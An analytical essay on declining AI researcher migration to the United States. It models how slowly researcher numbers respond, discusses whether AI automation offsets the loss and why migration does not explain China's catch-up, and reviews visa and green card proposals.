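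### How slowly the total changes

Suppose 20,000 foreign researchers with American doctorates work in the United States, and 4% of them, or 800 people, leave the country or the field each year. Each autumn 1,000 foreign students begin five-year doctorates, and 800 of them stay after graduating, so the total is steady. Then suppose the number of new students falls by a third in autumn 2026 and never recovers.

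| Year | Foreign graduates who stay | Researchers at end of year | Change since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 800 | 20,000 | |
| 2030 | 800 | 20,000 | 0% |
| 2031 | 533 | 19,733 | −1% |
| 2035 | 533 | 18,769 | −6% |
| 2040 | 533 | 17,766 | −11% |
| 2050 | 533 | 16,280 | −19% |

The total doesn't change for almost five years because the students who started before the fall are still graduating. After that, it shrinks slowly because each class is small compared with the number of people already working. It would take several more decades to reach 13,333, a third below where it began.

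A recovery would take just as long to appear. If enrollment returned to normal in 2031, the number of researchers would keep falling until the new students graduated in 2036.

Zeki's figures lead to a similar conclusion. If net migration were the only thing changing the number of AI researchers in the United States, ten years at the 2025 rate would leave that number slightly higher than it is now, but 14% lower than ten years at the 2022 peak rate would. Fewer departures also help, because a researcher who stays instead of leaving adds as much to the total as one who arrives.

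Clemens and colleagues calculate that if one third fewer foreigners had earned STEM doctorates each year from 2003 to 2023, the United States would have 11.5% fewer STEM workers with PhDs. This seems too high for a 20-year cut, because they subtract a third of all foreign-born workers with American doctorates, including some who graduated before 2003. There were 91,477 foreign-born workers with American doctorates in 2003 and 217,226 in 2023. If everyone in the 2003 group were still working in 2023, the cut would have removed only a third of the other 125,749, which is 6.7% of all STEM workers with PhDs. The true effect would be between 6.7% and 11.5%.

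### Could AI systems replace the missing researchers?

AI systems now do part of AI research, including much of the programming. If companies need fewer people as a result, a fall in migration matters less. There is little direct evidence about AI researchers, so the argument relies mostly on evidence about software engineers, who do similar work.

At Brookings, Sajadieh pointed to falling employment among software engineers aged 22 to 25, and Perrault said recent graduates were finding it harder to get jobs. He added that it was hard to tell whether AI was the cause, because many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic.

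By contrast, Sharat Raghavan, who leads economic research at LinkedIn, noted that many large technology companies had added software engineers in the previous year. He suggested that AI can increase demand for software engineers by making software easier to produce.

AI could either reduce or increase the number of researchers companies need. If AI lets each researcher do twice as much, a company that wants the same amount of research needs half as many people. If the lower cost leads it to want three times as much research, it needs 50% more people. Nobody at the event had figures showing which is happening in AI research.

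Perrault also mentioned a study, apparently by METR, a group that tests AI systems, in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower. (The automated transcript has "Meta".) An attempt to repeat the study failed because too few programmers would work without the tools, so the old result is a weak reason to doubt that AI can do more of the work now.

Automation would not necessarily protect the American lead, because Chinese companies use AI for programming and research too. It might still help the United States if research came to depend more on computing power and less on people.

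### Why migration can't explain China's progress

The gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed while migration to the United States was falling, but the timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other. Rogelberg reports that the American lead shrank from more than 300 points in May 2023 to 39 in March 2026 on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would have preferred the American model's answer about 85% of the time in 2023 and 56% in 2026.

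Lynch notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. The decline in migration is unlikely to be the cause, because too few researchers were missing. If net migration had stayed at its 2022 peak until then, the United States would have had at most about 4,700 more researchers, or roughly 2% of the American total, assuming net migration was no lower in 2023 than in 2024. A shortfall that small could have made a large difference only if the missing researchers were exceptional.

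China also improved largely with researchers it had trained itself. According to Rogelberg, the Hoover report found that nearly all the researchers behind DeepSeek's five main papers had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had also studied in the United States, and most of them had returned to China. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a newer study from Hoover and Stanford, which found that China now produces researchers of this caliber who have never trained, worked or published abroad.

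Russell Wald of HAI hypothesizes that China caught up quickly because its companies release their models openly and build on each other's work. That explanation would apply even if migration to the United States had never fallen. China's progress could also have caused the decline in migration, if better jobs at Chinese AI companies persuaded researchers to stay there.

### Proposals to attract more researchers

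Neufeld's most far-reaching proposal is to award H-1B visas to the workers with the highest pay. The government chose recipients at random until 2026, when it began to favor workers who are senior within their occupation. He says a mid-career acupuncturist earning $68,000 now has better odds than a young pediatric surgeon earning $260,000. His simulations suggest ranking by pay would raise the program's economic value by 88% over ten years.

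Pay is hard to fake, but ranking H-1B applicants by it would favor rich companies. A startup that pays partly in shares could fail to get a visa for a brilliant researcher while Google gets one for a well-paid manager. Universities would be less affected because they can hire outside the H-1B limit.

He also wants Congress to create a small pool of green cards for the highest-paid applicants, though this would do little for most of the people already waiting. In a paper for the Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2025), he wrote that the United States issues only about 60,000 green cards a year for skills and jobs, while more than a million approved applications are waiting. The queue would take about 17 years to clear even if nobody else joined it. He cites research finding that each extra year of waiting reduces the share of new PhDs who stay by more than five percentage points.

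Another proposal is an Office of Talent Assessment, which would identify the world's best scientists and recruit them with 80 green cards a year. In Zeki's data, the annual American net gain fell by almost 3,600 people between 2022 and 2025, so 80 more people a year would offset about 2% of that drop. The plan makes sense only if a few people matter enormously and officials can identify them. The government already issues about 10,000 O-1A visas a year to people with "extraordinary ability", although these are temporary.

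Neufeld also supports green cards for vetted citizens of allied countries who work on critical technologies, an idea from a bipartisan House committee. The proposal would include India but not China, where roughly 42% of the American-based authors at NeurIPS earned their first degrees. Supporters would probably see that exclusion as a strength because the program is meant for defense projects.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites a survey in which 60% of noncitizen AI PhDs working in the United States reported serious immigration difficulties. It proposes visa routes for AI scientists, separate from wider immigration reform and southern border policy. Keeping the issues apart could make a law easier to pass. In the Hoover Institution's *America Is Closing the Door to Talent*, Paola Sapienza also treats them separately, praising tighter border control while warning about the rules for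 scientists and engineers. But Congress would have to define "AI scientist", and employers would have a strong incentive to describe ordinary programmers as AI scientists.

Critics of more open policies object that foreign students take places from Americans, pass technology to rival countries or mainly benefit the countries they return to. Shvadron and colleagues argue that their results answer the last two objections. Their patent data suggest that the United States gains more than the countries the graduates move to. But the data are much less useful for detecting espionage, because someone who steals a company's secrets is unlikely to cite them in a patent.
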